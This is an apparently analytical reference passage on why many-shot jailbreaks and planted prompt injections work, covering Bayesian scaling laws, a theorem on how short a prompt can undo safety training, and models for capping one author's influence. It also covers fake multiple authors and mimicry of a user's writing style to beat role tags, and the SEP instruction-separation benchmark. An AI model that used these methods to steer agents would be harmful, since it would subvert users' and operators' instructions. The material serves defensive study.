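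Arora and colleagues conclude only that a Bayesian reading is compatible with how real models behave, and they do not claim to have shown that models are Bayesian learners. The good fit of the other curves also weakens any claim about the law's parameters. P_bad can be read from the data as the level where the curve flattens out, but the prior and P_good have to be inferred, and they mean what their names suggest only if the law is right.

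### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Subject to that caution, the most direct evidence on what safety training changes comes from Arora and colleagues, who fitted their law to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The Base version was trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, while the Instruct version was also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

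Instruct had a lower prior on the harmful requests and on all three unwanted personality traits. As examples accumulated, however, the fitted posterior for the unwanted behaviour approached its maximum in both versions. Instruction tuning had made the behaviour less likely at first but no harder to learn from context. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with the original training, to change what the model knows about each task.

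This result comes from only one pair of models from one developer, but it agrees with the results from the GINC networks, where light supervised fine-tuning also changed the prior first. It also makes the table of priors relevant in practice, since a training method that mainly changes the prior moves a model down the rows, where the number of examples grows slowly.

### A theoretical limit on lowering the prior

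Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already proved a theorem with the same logarithm in it. They assign every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for a behaviour such as politeness, and they write the model as a mixture of two components:

model = α × bad component + (1 − α) × good component

The weight α corresponds to ρ_bad. The theorem needs two further conditions. Text drawn from the bad component must favour it over the good one by an average log-likelihood ratio of more than β per sentence, however much text has come before. And the bad component's expected score must stay below some negative threshold after every possible prompt. If both hold, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score to within ε of the threshold or lower, and its length in sentences is

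(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

For any α above zero, however small, such a prompt exists. Only removing the bad component altogether would avoid the result.

Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 for two behaviours in Llama models, so α is between 1 in 66 million and 1 in 11 trillion. They put β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, even the values least favourable to an attacker give a prompt length of only about seven sentences.

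Common safeguards increase the prompt length an attacker needs, but a long enough prompt still works. If the operator places a well-behaved text at the start of the context, the prompt length guaranteed to suffice grows roughly in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more. If the application generates n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the guaranteed length increases by only (log n)/β sentences. With β = 5, choosing from a thousand answers adds less than one and a half sentences.

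### Is a model a mixture of separable components?

In principle, a model is easy to split into two components. Wolf and colleagues point out that the training text came from many sources, which can be sorted into better- and worse-behaved groups, with each group treated as a component. But the theorem needs a bad component that stays bad whatever precedes it and stays distinguishable at every length, and these conditions are much harder to satisfy. A real source of rude text is not rude after every possible opening, and a polite one sometimes quotes rude people. Wolf and colleagues show that the second condition can be relaxed somewhat.

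They also acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract a model's true components, so for their experiments they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to show the unwanted behaviour and treated that copy as the bad component. The ordinary chat model's output distribution moved towards the copy's as they fed it longer text from the copy. They estimated from the measured curve that the behaviour would change after about three sentences, which was close to where it did change. An opening text that encouraged good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence.

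The experiment supports the predicted dynamics better than the premise, because any model that imitates its context will move towards the distribution its context came from, whether or not that distribution was already a separate part of the model. Wolf and colleagues offer some independent evidence for the premise. They found that Llama models' internal representations of well- and ill-behaved inputs form clusters. But this shows that the model can tell the two kinds of input apart, which is less than the theorem requires.

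The estimate of β was about five times larger for the model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of safety training, than for the original pretrained model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each example of it counts for more. If so, the two effects work against each other. Ignoring the smaller terms in the formula, a fivefold rise in β would cancel the benefit of reducing α from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion. Arora and colleagues' comparison gives no sign of such a rise, but it used a different model and method, so the conjecture remains open.

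### Belief dynamics and activation steering

The Bayesian law assumes that only training can change the prior. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) changed it while the model was running. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They computed each vector as the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

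In their model, steering shifts the prior and examples supply the evidence, so the two add up on the log-odds scale:

log-odds = b + a × m + c × n^η

Here b is the log-odds of the target behaviour before any examples or steering, m is the strength of the steering, and a is its effect per unit. The last term is the evidence from n examples, scaled by c. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so each additional example adds less evidence than the one before.

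Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and beliefs, using up to 128 examples. They fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. They also predicted how many examples it would take for the target behaviour to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. Steering towards the behaviour reduced that number, and steering away raised it.

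Bigelow and colleagues fitted the additive formula to averages over many contexts, not to individual responses, and considered only two alternatives at a time. The formula failed when steering was very strong. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers of the network, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

The exponent η makes a lower prior more valuable than the earlier table suggests. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero at n* = (−b/c)^(1/η) examples. If η is 0.5, an illustrative value, and the first example has a likelihood ratio of 4, overcoming a prior of one in a million takes about 99 examples instead of 10, and overcoming a prior of one in a trillion takes about 397 instead of 20. An attacker can still succeed by adding enough examples.

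It is unsettled why additional examples count for less. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar curve to models that infer a hidden graph from their context, and attributes the diminishing returns to correlated observations. A Bayesian learner should discount examples that partly repeat one another. But Bigelow and colleagues introduced the exponent to match power laws that others had measured, and did not derive it from dependence between the examples. The steady accumulation in the ten-sentence calculation is best read as an upper limit on how fast evidence builds up.

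### Falck and colleagues' martingale test

This leaves open whether language models are Bayesian at all. A good fit to a Bayesian curve is weak evidence when other curves fit just as well, so *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the observations carries no information.

Suppose a model is given 50 flips of a biased coin and puts the probability of heads at 30%. It then generates 25 more flips, adds them to its context and predicts again. The new prediction may differ in any single run, but under the martingale property the average over many runs should still be 30%, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin. If the average drifts, the model is treating its own output as evidence about the coin.

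Most of the models passed with coin flips when the generated runs were short (25 flips), though GPT-4 was the main exception. Models failed more often on runs of 100. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical dataset written in words. In a separate coin-flip test, the uncertainty of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B shrank more slowly than it should have as they saw more data.

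Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They mostly kept their runs short because, they note, a small chance of error at each step accumulates over a long run. With a 1% chance per step, about 63% of 100-step runs would contain at least one error. They also deliberately used small artificial datasets, which differ from ordinary language tasks.

### Later replies

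Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the failures rule out exact Bayesian inference, and measure how far the models fall short of it. They compared the predictions of two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, after mixing in a 1% uniform distribution to avoid extreme values. After 256 coin flips, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than the ideal predictor by 0.020 bits per prediction, and the 14-billion-parameter model by 0.011. A gap of 0.020 bits means the model gave the actual outcome about 1.4% less probability than the ideal predictor did, on average.

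They also checked a non-Bayesian explanation, in which the model copies the frequencies it has seen. Such a predictor gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared, but the Qwen models gave these symbols some probability. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictor, especially when they had seen few examples. With more data the two predictors converge, so the comparison stops being informative.

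Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in the context. Its average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not establish it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A model whose average is stable can also still be wrong.

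The most recent evidence is less favourable. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models' beliefs are consistent and whether they reach a known correct posterior, and found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophy paper, reasonably argues that trained networks can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but that Xie and colleagues' theorem does not show that they do so on arbitrary prompts.

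Other accounts explain many-shot jailbreaking without Bayes' rule. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats it as a gradual drift resembling fine-tuning, with each example acting like a small training step. The difference matters for understanding the mechanism but less for security, because on either account each example pushes the model in the same direction, and enough of them can outweigh its initial tendency. A defence that relied on models departing from Bayes' rule would help little unless the departures happened to favour the user.

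### Longer contexts and newer models

Arora and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues both fitted curves to open-weight models, all from 2024. Arora and colleagues used contexts of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and discarded the last tenth because many models performed worse there. These results therefore cannot show how well developers have since protected newer models against much longer contexts.

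A low rate of unwanted behaviour on short prompts mainly reflects the prior, so a test of long-context robustness has to report how the rate changes as examples accumulate. The one-demonstration defence paper describes a trade-off among existing protections. Training the model further or changing its internal activations requires access to its weights or activations, while filters and protective prompts work from outside but may weaken as the hostile context gets longer.

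### Examples with a single author

All the Bayesian formulas above treat examples as evidence regardless of who wrote them. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) explicitly assumes, for its proof, that the examples are independent given the task. This assumption is reasonable if the examples are genuine samples of what the user or operator wants done.

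An attacker's hundred examples all result from one decision, so a reader who knows this learns almost nothing more about the task after the first one. Bigelow and colleagues' exponent reduces the weight of later examples by the same amount whether one person or a hundred people wrote them. A formula would need a variable for the writer to limit how much one writer can contribute, and neither theirs nor the Bayesian scaling law has one.

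## A model with several sources of differing reliability

A Bayesian account can represent writers by adding hidden variables. Each passage in the context gets a source, and each source gets a reliability. The task is still what the reader wants to infer, where "reader" means any person or model that updates on the text. The probability of the whole context then becomes a product with one factor per source:

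p(context | task) = Π [ Σ p(R_s) × p(all passages by s | task, R_s) ]

The product runs over the sources s, and the sum runs over the possible values of R_s, the reliability of source s. The single-task model is the special case of one source that is certain to be reliable. Philosophers and statisticians have studied such models for decades, mostly for witnesses and measuring instruments, so most of the parts already exist, but these parts need some changes to account for writers who want to mislead.

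### One report from a source of known accuracy

Take a question with K possible answers, exactly one of which is right. A source names the right answer with probability r and otherwise picks one of the K − 1 wrong answers at random. If the source names answer X, that report had probability r if X is right, and (1 − r)/(K − 1) if some other answer is right. The likelihood ratio in favour of X is therefore

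(K − 1) × r / (1 − r)

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) use the four-option version, 3r/(1 − r), as a benchmark for how far a hint should move a model's answer. The formula does not include the prior, so a report from a given source shifts the log-odds of X by the same amount on every question.

| Accuracy r | 2 options | 4 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
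| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 27 | 891 |

A source that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1, so its reports should not change the odds. A source that does worse than chance has a ratio below 1, so its report counts against the answer it names. With four options, a report from a source that is right 10% of the time divides the odds of the answer it names by three.

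The large numbers in the last column depend on errors being random. With a hundred options, a source that guesses will rarely name X by accident, but one meant to convince the reader of X will name it every time. Suppose two sources each tell the truth with probability 0.6 on a four-option question. The first guesses the rest of the time, so its overall accuracy is 0.7 and its ratio is 7. The second names X the rest of the time. It is certain to report X if X is right and does so with probability 0.4 if X is wrong, so its ratio is only 2.5. With a hundred options, the first source's ratio would rise to 151, while the second's would stay at 2.5.

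### Learning reliability from a record

A reader who can check a source's past statements can estimate its accuracy. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for yes-or-no questions, starting with every accuracy between 0 and 1 equally probable. After c right and w wrong statements, the distribution over the source's accuracy is Beta(c + 1, w + 1), which narrows as the record grows. Its mean is (c + 1)/(c + w + 2), so the next report has a likelihood ratio of (c + 1)/(w + 1).

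A source with no record has a likelihood ratio of 1. A source with eight right statements and one wrong has an estimated accuracy of 82% and a ratio of 4.5. A second report that agrees with the first adds a factor of only 3.3, because both depend on the same uncertain reliability. If the source is less reliable than its record suggests, both reports are more likely to be wrong. Ten agreeing reports from this source have a combined ratio of 3,978, whereas treating them as independent would give 3.4 million. The combined ratio still has no upper limit, but in the long run it grows as a power of the number of reports instead of exponentially.

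These figures apply to ten separate observations by one source. Huang and colleagues count copies of a single observation only once.

### The patient deceiver

A source's track record predicts its next statement only if the source produces that statement in the same way as the earlier ones. This is a fair assumption for instruments. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give the example of archaeologists who test a dating technique on artefacts with dates carved into them. The technique works the same way on a test artefact as on any other. But a human writer can be accurate where somebody is likely to check and dishonest where lying benefits them.

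Suppose the supplier's site contains 98 statements that anyone can verify, such as its address, opening hours and product dimensions, and all of them are correct. The formula above then gives its next yes-or-no claim a ratio of 99, even if the claim is that its products are safer than a competitor's. Making the 98 true statements takes the supplier almost no effort. If the safety claim is found to be false, the ratio for the following claim falls only to 49.5.

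In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second agent gains by building a reputation through accurate information or useful services, and Sobel describes when it then benefits from exploiting that reputation. A reader could guard against this by keeping separate records of a source's accuracy on trivial and consequential claims. But few sources would have a long record on consequential claims, and the reader may discover an error too late for the decision at hand.

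Psychologists who study how children learn from other people split a source's reliability into knowledge and intent. In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012) model how children reason about both, starting from the observation that testimony need not be true. Eaves later fitted a model to studies across a wide age range and found that children's reasoning about intent develops clearly as they get older, while their reasoning about knowledge hardly changes. Counting a source's right and wrong statements merges the two. An ignorant source makes mistakes on all kinds of questions, while a knowledgeable source with bad intentions may give wrong answers only where they matter.

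### Sources without a record

An agent that fetches an unfamiliar web page has no record to consult. Bovens and Hartmann's model is a simple way to proceed. It has two kinds of source. A reliable one always reports correctly, while an unreliable one is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability a whether or not the claim is true. Let ρ be the probability that the source is reliable (this ρ is unrelated to the task priors in Arora and colleagues' scaling law). One positive report then multiplies the odds of the claim by

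1 + ρ / [(1 − ρ) × a]

The report also changes the reader's opinion of the source. If the claim is implausible, the report lowers the reader's trust in the source more than it raises their belief in the claim. Suppose that ρ and a are both 0.5 and that the reader initially gives the claim a probability of 1%. A positive report raises that probability to 2.9% and lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 50% to 2%.

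If the same source reports the same claim n times, a^n replaces a in the formula. With both values at 0.5, the ratio is 3 after one report, 5 after two and 1,025 after ten. Repetition helps because a randomizer would rarely give the same answer ten times in a row, so agreement suggests that the source is reliable. This effect can be surprisingly strong. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second report from a new source is worth more than a second report from the old one only if

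2 × (1 − ρ) × (1 − a) < 1

The condition fails when ρ and a are both 0.1. Two reports from one source then have a ratio of about 12, compared with 4.5 for one report from each of two sources. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) use this kind of result to challenge the common view that varied evidence always confirms a hypothesis more strongly.

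Further positive reports can instead lower confidence when they concern different claims. Suppose that a good supplier has each of several rare merits with probability 0.3, and a mediocre one with probability 0.1. The page is reliable with probability 0.5, and otherwise claims any given merit with probability 0.9, whether or not the supplier has it. If the page claims one merit, the likelihood ratio in favour of a good supplier is 1.20. The ratio falls to 1.10 for two claimed merits and 1.04 for three, because a page that claims every rare merit is probably unreliable. Bovens and Hartmann identify the general conditions under which a second positive report lowers confidence in this way.

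In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) tested whether readers can learn a source's reliability by comparing its reports with their own uncertain beliefs. They simulated readers using Bovens and Hartmann's model and others using Olsson's, which also allows for sources that systematically lie. Each reader began with a trust of two-thirds, received ten reports from one source and updated its trust after each. When the readers started with no information about the hypothesis, they were about as accurate as a reader whose trust never changed. Readers using either model failed to recognise a systematic liar, because consistent lies look the same as consistent truths to a reader who begins by trusting the source. Knowing how often such hypotheses were true helped readers using Olsson's model in some cases, but large errors remained.

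An agent reading a web page can therefore learn little about the author's reliability from the text, so the value of ρ has to come mostly from outside it.

### A cap on one author's influence

Reports from Bovens and Hartmann's randomizer agree only by chance. Someone who plants ten sentences can easily make them all agree, which corresponds to a = 1. The ratio then no longer grows with n, which suggests a limit on what any one author can contribute.

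The following bound is this reference's own derivation. Let ρ be the probability that the page's author is informative about the task, meaning that the text depends on the task in the way the single-task model assumes. If the author is uninformative, the text doesn't depend on the task. Assume the worst case, in which an uninformative author imitates the "recommend" task perfectly, so that every text is as probable from this author as from an informative one when the task really is "recommend".

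Write P_rec for the probability of the page's text under "recommend" according to the single-task model, and P_sum for its probability under "summarise". If the task is "recommend", the text has probability P_rec with either kind of author. If the task is "summarise", the text has probability ρ × P_sum + (1 − ρ) × P_rec. With L = P_rec/P_sum, the likelihood ratio for "recommend" is

1 / [(1 − ρ) + ρ/L]

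Since ρ/L cannot be negative, the ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ), however long the text is. Under "summarise", the page always has a second explanation, that its author would have written it anyway. This explanation has a prior probability of 1 − ρ, and more text of the same kind does not weaken it.

The table applies this formula to the planted sentences from the earlier calculation, each with a ratio of 4.

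| Planted sentences | ρ = 1 (no cap) | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 13.9 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | none | 100 | 10 | 2 |

With ρ at 0.9, the ten sentences lower the odds in favour of "summarise" from a million to one to about 100,000 to one. Without the cap, they brought the odds to even. The first sentence contributes a factor of 3.1, the second 2.1, the third 1.4 and the fifth only 1.03. The factors shrink because each sentence also makes it more probable that the author is uninformative.

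Merdes and colleagues criticise models of this type because the prior for reliability, unlike the prior for the hypothesis, keeps its influence as evidence accumulates. They are right that such a model does not really learn whom to trust. But this property is useful for an agent that reads hostile text, because an author cannot overcome the agent's initial doubt by writing more.

A value of 0.9 is far too high for the supplier's page, because the supplier wrote it before the user asked for anything. With ρ near zero, the cap is near 1 and the planted sentences have almost no effect on the inferred task. Other documents should have a higher ρ, such as a file of notes in the user's own project folder, which may be good evidence of what the user wants. The supplier's page may also be quite reliable about delivery times but provide no evidence of what the user wants, so each source needs a separate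 ρ for each kind of question.

Perfect imitation is an assumption about what the reader expects, and a reader who underestimates attackers loses much of the protection. Suppose the reader believes that an uninformative author produces each "recommend" sentence with 90% of the probability it would have under the real task. With ρ at 0.9, ten planted sentences then give a ratio of about 27, and a hundred give a ratio of about 339,000. A small misjudgement per sentence accumulates as the evidence did in the single-task model.

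### When every sentence gets a new reliability

The cap holds only if one reliability covers everything an author writes. A defence that judges each sentence separately, without carrying over its judgement of the previous one, in effect draws a new reliability each time. In Bovens and Hartmann's diagrams, one reliability variable can point to all of an instrument's reports, or each report can have its own. Separate variables are correct only when each report comes from a different instrument.

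Suppose a planted sentence has probability 0.8 under "recommend" and 0.2 under "summarise", again a ratio of 4. If ρ is 0.9 and an author is drawn afresh for each sentence, the probability under "summarise" becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the ratio falls to 0.8/0.26, or about 3.1. The capped model gives the same ratio for the first sentence, but here the tenth counts just as much, so the combined ratio for ten sentences is about 76,000. This reduces odds of a million to one against "recommend" to about 13 to one. The attacker needs 13 sentences to make "recommend" the more probable task, compared with 10 if the reader has no doubts about the author.

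### When one author looks like six

An attacker can also gain influence by posing as many authors, which is known in computer security as a Sybil attack. If the reader treats six pages as the work of six independent authors, each with ρ at 0.9, each page can contribute a factor of up to 10, and together they can contribute a factor of up to a million. This undoes the effect of the cap. Lowering ρ to 0.5 raises the number of pages needed to reach a million from 6 to 20.

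If the reader assigns even a 10% probability to one person having written all six pages, the combined ratio cannot exceed about 100. The argument is the same as before, with a prior probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 that all six pages come from a single uninformative author. Estimating whether reports share an origin is a separate problem.

A reader can also make the mistake of counting too few sources. Role tags identify the tool that delivered a passage, so a reader that treated each tag as one source would assign everything the browser fetched to a single author. Ten honest pages that agreed would then provide little more evidence than one, and a single hostile page would reduce the reader's trust in the other nine. The reader has to assign reliability to whoever wrote the text, and it needs a way to tell how many writers there are.

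### Huber's contamination model

Statisticians have long studied how to limit the damage from bad data without identifying which data are bad. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, starts from the product of likelihood ratios that decides between two hypotheses. One factor close to zero or infinity can determine the whole product, whatever the other observations show. Huber's remedy is to restrict every factor to a range between two fixed numbers, c′ and c″:

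restricted ratio = max(c′, min(c″, ratio))

Huber proved that this test has the best possible worst-case performance when the true distribution lies in certain neighbourhoods of the assumed one, such as the Huber contamination neighbourhood introduced earlier, in which a limited share of the observations may be arbitrary. *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007) explains that a standard test can deteriorate rapidly when the true distribution departs only moderately from the assumed one, so the designer prepares for the worst distribution nearby.

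Capping each factor would have helped the single-layer network in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, where one altered example could make it produce any output. A cap does much less against planted text, because none of the ten sentences is extreme. A cap of 10 leaves their ratios of 4 unchanged. A cap of 2 reduces their product to 1,024, but the attacker can get back to a million by writing 20 sentences instead of 10. A strict cap also weakens honest evidence, including clear statements by the user.

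The protection depends on what counts as one observation. If each sentence is an observation, the theory assumes that most sentences are genuine, an assumption the author of a web page can easily violate. The theory instead assumes that most authors are genuine if everything by one author counts as a single observation. The 1/(1 − ρ) cap can be understood as a Huber-type limit on an author's whole contribution, with 1 − ρ as the contaminated share.

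*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) extends Huber's test in two ways that suit agents. First, each hypothesis can include many distributions, as "recommend" does because a recommendation can be written in many ways. Second, the guarantee on false rejections holds even if the analyst decides when to stop after seeing the data, much as an agent keeps opening pages until it has seen enough. The method still assumes that an adversary can corrupt only a fixed fraction of the observations.

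### Senders with a stake in the answer

Contamination models allow the bad data to be anything. Economists instead ask what a self-interested writer would choose to say, which also gives predictions about sources that are neither honest nor simply hostile. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, consider a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. Crawford and Sobel show that, under standard assumptions, the sender then divides the possible values of what they know into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof and supplied a correct version, so the theorem stands.

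The supplier can illustrate why precise claims fail. Suppose the quality of its service is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants an accurate estimate, and the supplier wants the buyer's estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the buyer believed exact figures, the supplier would add 0.1 to every figure, and the buyer would learn to subtract it. The supplier can still credibly send one of two vague messages, "modest" for quality below 0.3 and "good" for quality above it. The buyer then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoint of each interval. A supplier with a quality of exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the messages. Suppliers below 0.3 prefer to send "modest", and the rest prefer "good".

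With this much bias, no equilibrium has three distinct messages, so long and detailed praise conveys no more than the choice between "modest" and "good". If the supplier wanted the estimate to be 0.25 too high or more, even two messages would fail and the buyer could learn nothing. How much the buyer learns depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree.

This result applies to claims that cost nothing to make. *Signaling Games* (2007) contrasts such messages with diplomas, which people can reasonably assume are not forged, and with celebrity endorsements, which cost the manufacturer money. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes Crawford and Sobel's approach from an older sense of persuasion, in which the receiver can verify information and the sender can withhold facts but not lie about them. Most web text consists of costless messages. A safety certificate that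 the agent can check with its issuer is verifiable information, and it should be assigned a higher reliability than the page that mentions it.

### An attacker who knows the task and the inference rule

Most of the formulas above give each text a fixed probability under each task. That is reasonable for an instrument, whose readings do not depend on how anyone interprets them. But an attacker who knows the reader's inference rule chooses text for its effect on what the reader infers, so changing the rule also changes the text.

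Accurate statistics about past attacks can mislead a reader once attackers adapt. Suppose that a feature appears in 90% of planted passages and 1% of honest ones. Its absence is then evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.10, or 9.9. If attackers learn this and avoid the feature, a reader who still uses the old statistics will multiply the odds that each planted passage is honest by 9.9, and will do worse than a reader who ignores the feature.

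The problem is harder when the attacker knows the task. The supplier in the running example wrote one page for all visitors, but an attacker who can see or guess the request can adapt the text to it. Suppose the attacker pushes for "recommend" only when the user has asked for something else. The planted text is then evidence *against* "recommend", like a report from a source with below-chance accuracy, and a reader who knew this could interpret it in reverse. But an attacker who expected that would reverse the text as well. If their interests are directly opposed, the only stable outcome is what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the text has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader ignores it.

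Whether a passage deceives therefore depends on the reader as well as the words. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying by the accepted meaning of a message and deception by how the audience interprets it. A lie doesn't deceive if nobody believes it, and true statements can deceive, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with accurate remarks about Rafael Nadal. Eilat and Neeman (2023) likewise argue that deception can only be judged against what the receiver expects in equilibrium.

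The cap survives better than an ordinary likelihood because it does not rely on what attackers have written in the past. It assumes that an uninformative author could have produced the text on the page, whatever that text is. The reader does, however, need to know which task the attacker is pushing. For a supplier's page that is easy to guess. If the attacker might equally well be pushing any of K tasks, an uninformative author imitates each one with probability 1/K, and the bound loosens to

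1 + K × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.9, the bound is 19 for two tasks and 9,001 for a thousand. The bound still does not depend on the length of the text, but a reader with no idea what an attacker might want has much less protection.

An attacker who cannot gain by writing more still has reason to seek a higher ρ, for instance by posting a comment on a site that the reader trusts. A reader who assigned one reliability to the whole site would then trust the comment as much as the editors' own writing. To prevent this, ρ has to depend on records that the attacker cannot write, such as which account posted the passage. An agent's context usually contains no such record beyond the role tags, so the model has to infer from the text who wrote it.

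## How language models infer who wrote a passage

To work out who wrote a passage, a model can use the passage's role tag and its wording. If the two are independent given the source, Bayes' rule combines them as follows:

p(source | tag, text) ∝ p(source) × p(tag | source) × p(text | source)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the prior probability that a passage in this context comes from a given source. The second is the probability that the application would put this tag on that source's text, and the third is the probability that the source would write these words.

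Suppose only the application can write tags, and it never puts a tool tag on the user's own messages. Then p(tool tag | user) is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Even if the sentences planted on the supplier's page matched the user's style perfectly, the tag would still rule out the user as their author.

A trained model may have learned that a tool tag on a user's text is improbable rather than impossible, which makes the tag one cue among many. Suppose that a tool tag is 1,000 times more probable on a web author's text than on a user's, and that each token of a passage is on average 1.1 times more probable if the user wrote it. The wording then outweighs the tag after 73 tokens. The true number would be higher because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the evidence from the wording still grows with the length of the passage, while the tag counts only once.

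Training puts little pressure on a model to rely on role tags rather than writing style, because the two nearly always agree in ordinary conversations. A model that uses style therefore predicts the next token about as well as one that uses the tags. Charles Ye, the first author of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrote on LessWrong (as charlescye) that he suspects models inherit much of their behaviour around roles from pretraining, before developers train them to follow instructions, and that later training would struggle to override it.

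Wording is still legitimate evidence of who wrote a passage, because a tag records only the channel the text came through. An ideal reader would use the tag to rule out some sources and the wording to choose among the rest.

The cap on one author's influence depends on this inference. Suppose the tag and the style lead a model to assign probability q to the user having written the planted sentences, and the sentences provide no evidence about the task if the supplier wrote them. By the same algebra as before, the sentences can multiply the odds of "recommend" by at most 1/(1 − q). This limit is 2 if q is 0.5 and 10,000 if q is 0.9999. A supplier who gains nothing by adding sentences can still gain by having the model mistake its sentences for the user's.

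### Instructions that turn up in data

The simplest way to study the inference is to move an instruction from one part of the context to another and see whether the output changes. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this into a formal measure. Each test item has a task s, a passage of data d and an unrelated instruction x. The model g receives x once among the data and once beside the task:

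separation = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures the difference between the two output distributions, and E is the average over items. A model scores zero if its output doesn't depend on where x is placed.

Nobody can compare two distributions over all possible outputs directly, so Zverev and colleagues looked for a word in the output that would show the model had carried out x. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, x asks what a group of crows is called, and the word is "murder". The practical score uses only the items where the word appears when x is beside the task. It is the share of those items where the word is absent when x is in the data.

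Their dataset, SEP, has 9,160 items. They tested nine models, putting tasks in the system message and data in the user message. The table shows five of the models. Its last column is a rough baseline, the score a model would get if it followed x equally often in either place and independently each time.

| Model | Follows x beside the task | Separation score | Score if placement made no difference |
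|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 36.7% | 73.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2% | 56.6% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.0% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 84.8% | 13.3% | 15.2% |

Gemma 2B had the highest score of the nine models, mostly because it seldom followed x, wherever it appeared. GPT-4 and Phi-3-mini scored close to the baseline. The baseline is somewhat too high, since a model probably finds the same items easy in both places, but it shows that placement had little effect on these two models.

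A model may score low because it failed to identify where x came from, or because it identified the source and followed x anyway. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that developers train models to respond to user messages, so following an instruction in one is often correct. GPT-4's score rose from 20.8% to 95.3% when the prompt marked out the data and told the model to follow nothing in it, which suggests that this training explains part of the result. GPT-4 had helped write the dataset, which may have given it an advantage, but it still carried out hundreds of the misplaced instructions.

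Fine-tuning raised the average score of the other seven models from 37.5% to 95.5%. It also reduced how often they followed x when it appeared beside the task, where they should follow it, from 67.8% to 50.0%. All these models are at least two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The measure is still useful, and *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes separating instructions from data in the architecture, also uses it.

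### Shortcuts in role training

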